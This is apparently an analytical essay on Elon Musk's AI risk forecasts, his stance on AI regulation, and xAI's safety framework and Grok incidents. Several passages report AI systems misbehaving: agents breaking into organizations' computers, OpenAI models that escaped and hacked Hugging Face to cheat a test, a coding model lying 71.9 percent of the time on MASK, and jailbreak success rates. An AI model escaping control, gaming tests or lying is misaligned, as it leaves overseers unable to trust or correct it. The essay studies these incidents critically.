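Musk's best-known number about AI is a probability without a deadline. In Riyadh he said the chance of AI going bad "could be 10% to 20%". In March 2025 he gave the same range for killer robots wiping out humanity, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). He gave it again that June for human annihilation and said he agreed with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, according to Podex's *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk*, a summary of the Y Combinator talk. AI could go bad in many ways that leave most people alive, so the first event should be more likely than the other two. His use of one range for all three suggests that it reflects a general level of worry rather than a calculation.

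In July 2026, *The Economist*'s editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he had changed his view, and he said the risk was "not zero". When she asked again about the 10 to 20 percent figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

Musk has not said when the disaster would happen, so nobody can mark the forecast wrong. A 15 percent chance within ten years is a much more alarming claim than a 15 percent chance over the next three centuries. Even with a deadline, one safe outcome would be only weak evidence against his forecast. Suppose Musk says there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe by a certain year and a skeptic says 1 percent. Musk has then given a safe outcome a probability of 85 percent, and the skeptic has given it 99 percent. If the year passes safely, the evidence favors the skeptic by 0.99 divided by 0.85, or about 1.16 to 1. Someone who began by trusting the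 two equally should now trust the skeptic only slightly more, by 54 percent to 46 percent.

It would take about 15 separate tests of this kind, all with safe outcomes, to favor the skeptic by 10 to 1, but the world has only one history in which to test superintelligence. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, favoring Musk by 15 to 1, but if it were human extinction, nobody would be alive to consider that evidence.

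When Musk was asked in July 2026 whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, he said it was unlikely and compared people to chimpanzees living alongside a much more intelligent species. If a permanent loss of human control is itself a catastrophe, then he thinks a catastrophe by 2036 is more likely than not, which is well above his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The two forecasts are consistent only if people might lose control and still live well. He seems to believe this, since in the same interview he called an "age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome.

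### How other forecasters did

Musk deserves credit for expecting AI to become powerful quickly. Byron Reese, an author who later discussed the Edge comment in *Entrepreneur* magazine, thought the kind of AI seen in films was a century or more away, an estimate that now looks much too long.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that progress most surprised the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly.

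The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. It reached 94 percent by September.

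The skeptics' record is mixed. Marcus was right that Musk's date of 2025 was too early, and says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on such forecasts and got no answer. But Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a prediction about AI's progress in mathematics, Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy", and Schmidt was right.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, though they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it scored had mostly predicted too much progress, but people who publish bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists.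 Todd found that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that whatever they say will happen in six months will probably happen in six to 18. If the rule works for Musk, the roughly 20 months he allowed in April 2024 could stretch to five years, and AI smarter than any one human would arrive by about the middle of 2029. He would then have been wrong about the date but much closer than most experts. For example, if AI outperformed people at everything in 2030, his 2020 forecast would be off by about five years and the study he answered in 2017 by 30.

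For someone deciding whether to prepare, a warning that comes five years too early is more useful than one that comes 30 years too late. But people remember the missed dates and may take the next one less seriously. Musk insisted in the Edge comment that he was not "crying wolf", though the wolf in that fable does eventually come, later than the boy said it would.

### Power, misbehavior and catastrophe

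Musk warned that AI would become powerful, that it would do things its makers did not want, and that the result might be catastrophic. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 supports Musk's claim about how powerful AI would become. He contributed to that progress as one of the people building the technology, and he has said that founding OpenAI sped AI up. But Todd's scoring covers what AI can do, so it cannot test whether Musk was right to be afraid.

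The evidence on misbehavior became much stronger in 2026. Several leading developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into real organizations' computers without permission, in some cases during security tests. Musk had written in the Edge comment that it "remains to be seen" whether companies could keep their systems from escaping into the internet, and they could not always do so. The first disclosure came about 20 months after his ten-year limit, a small error for a forecast of that length. The systems were not superintelligent, though, and the harm was far smaller than he had feared.

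These incidents make a catastrophe seem somewhat more likely, because they show that developers can lose control of a system they are watching closely. They do not show that people would be unable to regain control. People have done so in the cases made public so far, but those cases would not include an agent that nobody caught. Any estimate of how likely a much more capable system would be to do lasting damage, including Musk's 10 to 20 percent, is still a matter of judgment.

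A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. If it frightens developers into testing their systems more carefully and nothing goes wrong, the person who gave it will look foolish despite having done some good. Musk could make this argument about the ten years after the Edge comment, since he paid for some of the safety research done then. But the argument works only to the extent that people heeded him. If nobody did, his warnings cannot have prevented anything, and the absence of a disaster by November 2024 counts fully against his forecast.

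## What Musk has supported and opposed on AI rules

For most of the years Musk called for AI regulation, there were few rules for him to support or oppose. Since 2023, he has had to take positions on a proposed moratorium, a California bill, a European code and several state laws, many of which would bind his own company.

Some of these rules address catastrophic risk and require developers to test whether a model could help kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Others are meant to stop AI from discriminating against job or loan applicants, or to make companies disclose what data they trained a model on. Musk's warnings were mostly about catastrophe, so he can oppose a discrimination or disclosure law without contradicting them, but opposing a law on catastrophic risk would be much harder to reconcile with them.

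### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by every key developer. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

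The list of signatories reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* describes Musk as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter". He already had another company, X.AI Corp. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that it was formed on March 9, 20 days before Kahn's report. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* names Musk as the sole director and his money manager, Jared Birchall, as the secretary. The press didn't find the filing until April, so people who read the letter when it came out probably didn't know that one of its most famous signatories had registered an AI company.

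Registering a company takes little more than a form and a fee, so it does not show that Musk was training anything in March. He did not break the terms of the pause later either. The limit applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, released that November, fell short of GPT-4 in the company's own tests. But for the same reason, the pause would barely have slowed him down. A new company could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips and training a smaller model while OpenAI held off on training a successor to GPT-4. A man frightened of AI might have signed the letter, but so might a competitor who was behind, so Musk's signature is weak evidence of his motives. The letter itself does not depend on those motives, since people with no such company, like Stuart Russell, signed it too.

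Musk signed the letter calling for an AI pause without expecting the pause to happen. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk said at a technology conference in France that June that he had wanted to state his view "for the record". Signing a letter that will probably fail is not dishonest, but the letter is a poor example of Musk's advice being ignored, because he already expected people to ignore it.

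The people who rejected the pause also had reasons other than complacency. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought that if the research stopped in the United States, it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem, meaning that each company might be better off if all of them stopped but would lose by stopping alone. The letter proposed a government moratorium, which addresses Pichai's objection within one country but not Hinton's.

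At the same conference Musk repeated his call for strong regulation.

### California's SB 1047

The best evidence that Musk wanted regulation even when it would bind his own company is a post from August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million developing a model, or whose model passed a threshold of computing power. Quartz reported that these companies would have to put safeguards in place, test their models for safety and be able to shut them down instantly. The state's attorney general could take action against a developer whose model caused severe harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

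On August 26 Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill." He compared AI with other products that governments regulate because they may endanger the public, as he had in 2017. In the same post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote, "For over 20 years, I have been an advocate for AI regulation". That would mean he started by 2004, ten years before his first known request for oversight. Nine months earlier he had told Lex Fridman "over a decade". He put the longer figure in writing more than a year before he repeated it to Joe Rogan, so it was not just a slip in a long conversation.

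His support for the bill went against xAI's interest. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) points out that the bill would have applied to the company even if Musk kept his pledge to leave California. Most of the people he might have been expected to agree with opposed it. Yann LeCun of Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen were against it. So were the Democratic politicians Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and London Breed, according to a Fortune (2024) article published on the day of the Assembly's vote. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic offered cautious support after lawmakers changed the bill, according to Benton Institute's *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*.

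Musk's support for the bill seems more likely to have been sincere than a reaction to OpenAI's opposition. The bill would have put the same duties on xAI, which was younger and smaller than OpenAI and would probably have found the paperwork harder to afford. xAI was also linked to one of the bill's sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to Pastis, xAI's website named the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser when the company launched in 2023. Musk's support was consistent with what he had been saying since 2017 and the advice he had chosen to take, though the press called it unexpected.

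Musk's post was cautious and came late. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it two days after he wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people were using them for anything risky. Musk's complaint about governments is fair in this case, because he publicly backed a specific bill against catastrophic risk, somewhat against his own interests, and the governor rejected it.

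### In the Trump administration

Musk had much more influence over the federal government in early 2025 than when he met Barack Obama in 2015. He had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump, and from January to May he led the administration's drive to cut spending as a special government employee.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, ending its requirement to report safety tests. There is no good reason to think Musk caused this. Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, before Musk endorsed him, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. But Musk could have known about the promise when he decided to support Trump. He may have thought other issues mattered more, though he had been saying for years that AI was a greater danger than almost anything else. He does not seem to have publicly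 objected to the revocation or asked for a replacement.

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about the Obama meeting and then pointed out that it was not Musk's last visit to the Oval Office, according to The Ringer (2026). He then asked whether Musk had spoken to the current president about AI safety. Lopatto and Robertson write that the question was especially pointed because David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, was an old colleague of Musk's from PayPal. Neither account includes an answer from Musk, so finding out what he said under oath would require the official transcript.

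Musk reportedly testified that, while he was a government employee, he complained to White House officials about Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project. *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol, 2026) attributes this to an Ars Technica report on his deposition, the sworn questioning before the trial, and adds that he complained to help xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. The account is second-hand, and the motive may be OpenAI's interpretation. Musk had his own reasons for thinking OpenAI untrustworthy with powerful AI, but his public objection to Stargate in January 2025 was that its backers did not have the money.

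If the report is right, the episode contrasts awkwardly with 2015, when by his own account Musk spent an hour warning Obama about AI and asked for no favors for his companies. He may well have warned Trump in private too, and the lack of a record would prove little, as with the Obama meeting. His public silence means more, because he owns a social network, posts on it constantly, and used it that year to press the government on many other subjects.

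### xAI and the regulators

xAI's own positions fit the distinction between rules on catastrophic risk and other rules quite well. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far.

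Although xAI signed only one chapter, it still had to meet the act's transparency and copyright duties, and would have to show its compliance in some other way. It cooperated less than its main American rivals, but its choice was sensible for a company whose owner cares about catastrophe and thinks the other rules are a nuisance.

At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. The summary would mainly help authors and artists find out whether a company had used their work, and would reveal little about whether a model was dangerous.

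Still, the lawsuit is harder to reconcile with Musk's warnings than it first appears. In 2017 he told the governors that governments needed "insight" into AI laboratories before they could write good rules, and information about training data is a modest kind of insight. Some of that information bears on safety. For example, an outside expert would want to know whether a model was trained on detailed material about making viruses more infectious. A safety law could answer the objection about trade secrets by having developers give such details to a regulator in confidence, but Musk does not seem to have proposed one.

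xAI has also fought Colorado's AI law, which requires developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care that it does not discriminate. Savitt brought the law up at the trial after asking about racist and sexist training data. Musk had answered that "just because you may read something that is racist or sexist doesn't mean" you become so, according to Axios. When Savitt asked him to agree that AI might absorb human prejudices, Musk said that this was not the biggest risk. "The biggest risk would be that AI kills us all," he said, as The Ringer reported.

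That ranking is coherent, but it doesn't explain why he opposes the law, since someone can think one danger is worse than another and still want protection from both. Musk made a better argument to Rogan in 2025, when he said that a very powerful AI with the wrong political values could do terrible things. If he believes that discrimination law would lead developers to train AI to give false answers for the sake of fairness, then he would see Colorado's law as a danger and fighting it as part of AI safety. The argument would be stronger if he could show that the law requires a model to say anything false. The law regulates decisions about people's jobs and loans, and a bank can avoid discriminating against applicants without a chatbot that gives false answers about history.

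In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have campaigned for or against it, though it was the first American law that did part of what he had asked for in 2017. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as the training-data law. xAI appears to have sued only over the training-data law, which counts slightly in its favor.

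Musk's position is just as unclear on federal preemption, the proposal that Congress or the president should override state AI laws. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In June Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination", but his complaint was that it would increase the national debt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

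Federal preemption matters to Musk's claim because it could abolish state rules on catastrophic risk along with the rules he dislikes. Someone who wanted to keep only the rules on catastrophic risk would ask for a national law on it in exchange. OpenAI made roughly that argument about SB 1047 when it said the federal government should handle the matter. Musk has not publicly pressed for such an exchange, though he had more access to the federal government than almost anyone in the industry.

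### Rivals as inspectors

In July 2026 Musk proposed a different kind of oversight. He told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and give one another a week or two of early access to new models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the government would step in only if a company found a problem in a rival's model and the rival was not dealing with it. Musk wanted the system to begin "immediately" because he considered even six months a long time at the current pace of development.

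Musk wanted to keep officials out of the first stage because, he said, someone without deep technical knowledge would find it difficult to judge whether a model was safe to release. In 2017 he had expected nearly the opposite, that officials who looked into AI would quickly understand it and become "extremely afraid". Governments have also become better at judging models since then. Britain's institute had been testing advanced models for more than two years when Musk spoke, and in June 2026 Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government look at unreleased models. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol that month, though it called this a short-term step that it did not expect to become standard.

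Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already shared information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They did not show one another unreleased models, so Musk was asking for considerably more. But xAI was not a member, and joining would have been an easy way to start. Musk did say he would put aside his quarrel with Sam Altman if their companies had to talk.

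### "Dario is right"

On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could evaluate each new model properly. He also proposed letting independent evaluators into the laboratories, but he did not ask for a halt. Musk replied on X, "Dario is right."

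*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) counted Musk among three chief executives who had called for the industry to slow down, and most of the press read the post the same way. In a more specific reply, Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like that of its employees, while Musk made no commitments for xAI.

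Musk later narrowed his endorsement, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. He clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk but did not accept the whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI. Few other outlets seem to have noticed this important clarification. Musk had told Rogan in 2018 and again in 2025 that he had spent years trying to get people to slow AI down, yet he did not fully endorse a plan to do so when the head of one leading AI company proposed it and the head of another agreed.

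Musk may have thought that Amodei's plan would not work or that it would favor the companies already ahead, and both are respectable reasons to hold back. He has also offered an alternative, which many critics of the plan did not. But the concern about favoring leading companies applied equally to the six-month pause he endorsed in 2023, before he had a competing model of his own.

Three days after his post about Amodei, Musk again argued for peer review at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. He said companies should stop assessing their own models and let competitors test them, and he included xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies. He then mocked people who give AI a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they want. 澎湃新闻 explains that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while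 Altman had ruled out doing so in 2026, partly for safety reasons. The joke also applies to Musk, who has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 percent. His company SpaceX, which owns xAI, had filed for its own public offering that year.

### Whether peer review is weaker than a regulator

Musk has proposed or supported four main forms of oversight since 2017, and the government's role has shrunk in the latest one.

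| Year | Form of oversight | Who would check | What would happen if they found a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Public regulator | Government officials, after a period of study | They could enforce rules, as with cars, aircraft and drugs |
| 2023 | Referee | An independent third party | It would voice its concerns in public |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | The developer, under state law | The attorney general could take the developer to court |
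| 2026 | Peer review | Rival AI companies | They would raise the alarm, and government would act as a last resort |

Peer review is weaker than the regulator Musk asked for in 2017, because nobody would have to take part and the reviewers could not stop a release. It is closer to the referee he described to Fridman, who also had no enforcement power but was supposed to be objective. Competitors are not objective, and a company could exaggerate a problem to delay a rival's product. Companies might also review one another leniently, since each would soon need a favorable review of its own model. Every developer that took part would have to show its best unreleased work to the people most interested in copying it.

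The plan has advantages. Rival companies employ many of the people who best understand these systems and have a strong incentive to look for faults. They could start within weeks, whereas a new agency might take years to begin work. Chinese developers might conceivably join if Washington and Beijing both tolerated it, whereas no American regulator could inspect laboratories in China. If Musk had presented peer review as something to do while Congress wrote a law, it would have added to his earlier requests without weakening them.

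Its timing is a more serious weakness. Musk's reviewers would see a model a week or two before its release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 hacked the start-up Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. Rivals reviewing the models just before release could not have prevented that, but an inspector with access to the laboratory during testing might have.

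## How xAI has handled safety

Musk has warned for years that AI could escape human control, so one would expect his own laboratory to be unusually careful. Under his plan for peer review, xAI would show its unreleased models to rivals. Researchers at two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already publicly criticized its safety work. The main evidence of how xAI has handled safety is its safety framework (its published rules for testing models for severe dangers), the model cards it publishes with new versions of Grok, and its response when Grok went badly wrong.

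### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their deadline for publishing was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) is dated February 10, the day the Paris summit opened. (RMF stands for risk management framework.) It left the choice of tests and limits to "a future version". In a second draft ten days later, xAI filled in a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", for a test of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists had averaged 22.1 percent on that test, and the best AI models 35.4 percent.

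xAI had promised a final version within three months. In May the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI (2025) published the framework on August 20, more than three months late and nearly two years after Anthropic published its first one.

The August framework covers malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. It worked with outside experts to identify the steps needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, such as obtaining a restricted pathogen, and said it used filters to block help with them. For loss of control, it measured whether its models lie and whether they flatter users.

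xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. There was no limit for hacking, because outside testers had found xAI's models less capable than a human professional.

The first limit is looser than it sounds. If a model answers 5 percent of restricted questions and its refusals are independent, someone who asks 20 of them has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one answer. Refusals aren't independent in practice, and one answer may be of little use, but a person planning an attack can keep asking.

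The framework gives as an example of "speculation" the idea that a superintelligent system "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". It is fair to call the scenario speculative and hard to test, but the passage is surprising from a company run by Musk, who has warned of a similar danger since 2014. xAI kept it in the framework's June 2026 version, two months after Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone.

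xAI (2025) revised the framework on December 30, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, and kept both numerical limits. The law had little visible effect on how xAI tested its models, but it did turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

The current version, in effect since June 30, has stricter wording (xAI, 2026). xAI says it will develop or release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", and that it will carry out a full assessment at least once a year. The four main dangers are now weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, following the chapter of the EU code that xAI signed. The company has changed its mind about hacking and now says that leading models can give attackers "meaningful uplift".

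But the new text drops both numerical limits. It mentions "risk tiers" for each danger without listing them, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on tiers for the same four dangers. So an outsider cannot tell what xAI would find unacceptable. The company may have given more detail to the EU's AI Office, which can see the full frameworks of companies that signed the code.

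xAI says it "may" cut off the users involved or temporarily shut the system down if a model is already causing serious harm, but it does not commit to doing either.

### How xAI applied its limit on lying

The MASK test gives a model a reason to lie when answering a question, then asks it neutrally what it believes. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines a lie as a statement the model knows to be false and intends others to believe.

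Under the August 2025 limit, a model could lie in 49 of 100 such situations and still qualify for release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay from late summer 2025, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That goes slightly too far, since a system that lies about what it is doing would be harder to control. But the test mostly shows whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to, so a model that hid its actions for its own ends could pass.

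xAI exceeded the limit eight days after publishing it. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, almost 22 points too high. The company's reason was that the model was for coding. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the framework made no exception for particular uses. The excuse is also weak in itself, because a coding agent can change files and run programs, so its lies could do more damage than a chatbot's. In this case, crossing a threshold led to an explanation and not a delay.

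A year later Grok 4.6 had a dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from a change in grading, which no longer counts a model as lying when it is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since an actor playing a liar is not lying, but it means the new figure can't be compared directly with the old limit.

### What xAI published with each model

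| Model | Release | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | None at first; model card dated August 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | Model card dated the same day |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | Model card dated the same day |
| Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | Model card dated April 7 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | Model card, mainly about the model's abilities |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Model card dated the same day, corrected five days later |
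| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Company statements about results on two safety tests |

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. Both worked for competitors, which Barak acknowledged, but their complaint was easy to check. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It had not published the results, so nobody outside could judge them.

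The card that followed six weeks later rated the risk as low. Rivals had been late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 and published its safety report weeks afterwards. From Grok 4 Fast onward, xAI often published its model cards promptly, judging by the dates on its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

Grok 4.6 is a better test of how careful xAI is, because the company had caught up with its rivals by then. The model scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of AI ability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The stated main purpose of its model card is to show where the model is most useful, and the card has about 20 pages on abilities, followed by 11 on danger and safeguards.

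Some of the safety results are good. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's own tests on biological and chemical weapons, and ordinary jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) worked 0.04 percent of the time. But on another set of jailbreak attempts, the success rate rose from 1.5 percent with Grok 4.5 to 3.9 percent with Grok 4.6. xAI also gave outside evaluators a version without the usual restrictions and says they confirmed its findings on hacking.

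With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test from the 2025 draft, about three times the experts' average. xAI says the model is still below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but the public framework has no such thresholds, so readers can't check this claim. The score does not directly breach the draft's 15 percent limit. The best models already scored more than twice that in January 2025, so xAI probably meant the limit for a model that refuses dangerous questions.

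Musk worried in 2014 about self-improving AI, and one section of the card bears on that worry, though xAI does not treat it as a safety matter. According to the card, xAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make its own answers faster. The model tried 297 changes in five hours, and xAI put three of its proposals into use, which sped up text generation by 1.5 percent. The gain was small and engineers could inspect the code. But the card presents models that help train their successors as a route to faster progress, and xAI's framework does not list automated AI research as a danger. METR includes automated AI research among the abilities for which companies have set thresholds, and OpenAI and Anthropic both track it.

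Under the heading of behavior, the card gives results only for dishonesty and sycophancy. xAI also promises in its framework to test AI agents in closed environments, but the card reports no such tests for attempts to sabotage work or avoid oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of that kind.

xAI announced that Grok 4.7 set records for blocking dangerous requests on two tests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The HackerBench result deserves some caution because xAI built that test itself.

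### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the posts.

Four days later the company apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and attributed it to an update late on July 7, which had restored old instructions to the text Grok reads before it answers. The instructions were not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was replying to. When a user wrote something hateful, its reply was hateful too. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI removed them and said the underlying model was not to blame, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant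 to user prompts".

That explanation is plausible but omits some background. Musk had complained in June that Grok was parroting the traditional media, and days before the incident xAI had separately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company also had a warning in May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change by an employee and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

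Officials outside the United States reacted first. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, which had also insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. On July 14 the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Field reports in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* that Senator Elizabeth Warren later challenged the award in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

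### The sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many users replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results in public. Some of the pictures showed children.

The *New York Times* found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is not a neutral party, because X had previously sued it over its research and lost. Even the newspaper's lower figure is too high to be explained by a few users finding a loophole.

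The immediate cause was xAI's decision to let anyone use the image tool on a photograph of anyone, without that person's consent. xAI had said in November that its filters rejected requests for child sexual abuse material, but that was in a model card for a chatbot, and the filters evidently did not stop what users did with the image tool six weeks later.

Musk said in early January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 9 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting to the victims, since it turned the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14 X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. When Reuters reporters later gave the Grok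 chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualized images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general opened one on January 14 and then ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission began formal proceedings against X on January 26, and French prosecutors searched its Paris office in February. SpaceX took on these problems when it bought xAI that month. Since SpaceX listed its shares in June (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), outside investors have shared the cost of any fines.

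In the December 30 revision of its safety framework, xAI cited Grok's presence on X as a strength because the company could watch it in public and respond quickly. By then, people were already using Grok to undress others in images. The June 2026 version omits the passage but still lists public comments on X as one way to spot incidents.

### How the failures bear on catastrophic risk

Neither failure is evidence that Grok could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. But the July posts resemble Musk's 2014 example of a spam filter that gets rid of people. xAI told Grok to match the tone of a conversation, which seemed harmless, and got a result it did not want. The stakes were much lower than in Musk's example, and engineers fixed the problem by deleting a few lines of text.

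The incident is more worrying as evidence about the company. xAI changed a system that millions of people could see, apparently without a test that would have caught the effect, and the fault lasted 16 hours. A model quietly doing something dangerous inside a data center would be much harder to notice. Still, a laboratory that is careless with a social media account may be careful about viruses, so the July posts are no substitute for examining xAI's weapons-related safety tests.

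The images raise a different concern, because Grok was doing what users asked. xAI had to decide whether to give up a popular feature when the harm was obvious. It took about two weeks to do so, and tried a half-measure first. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its best model would face a similar decision with far more money at stake.

### Outside ratings

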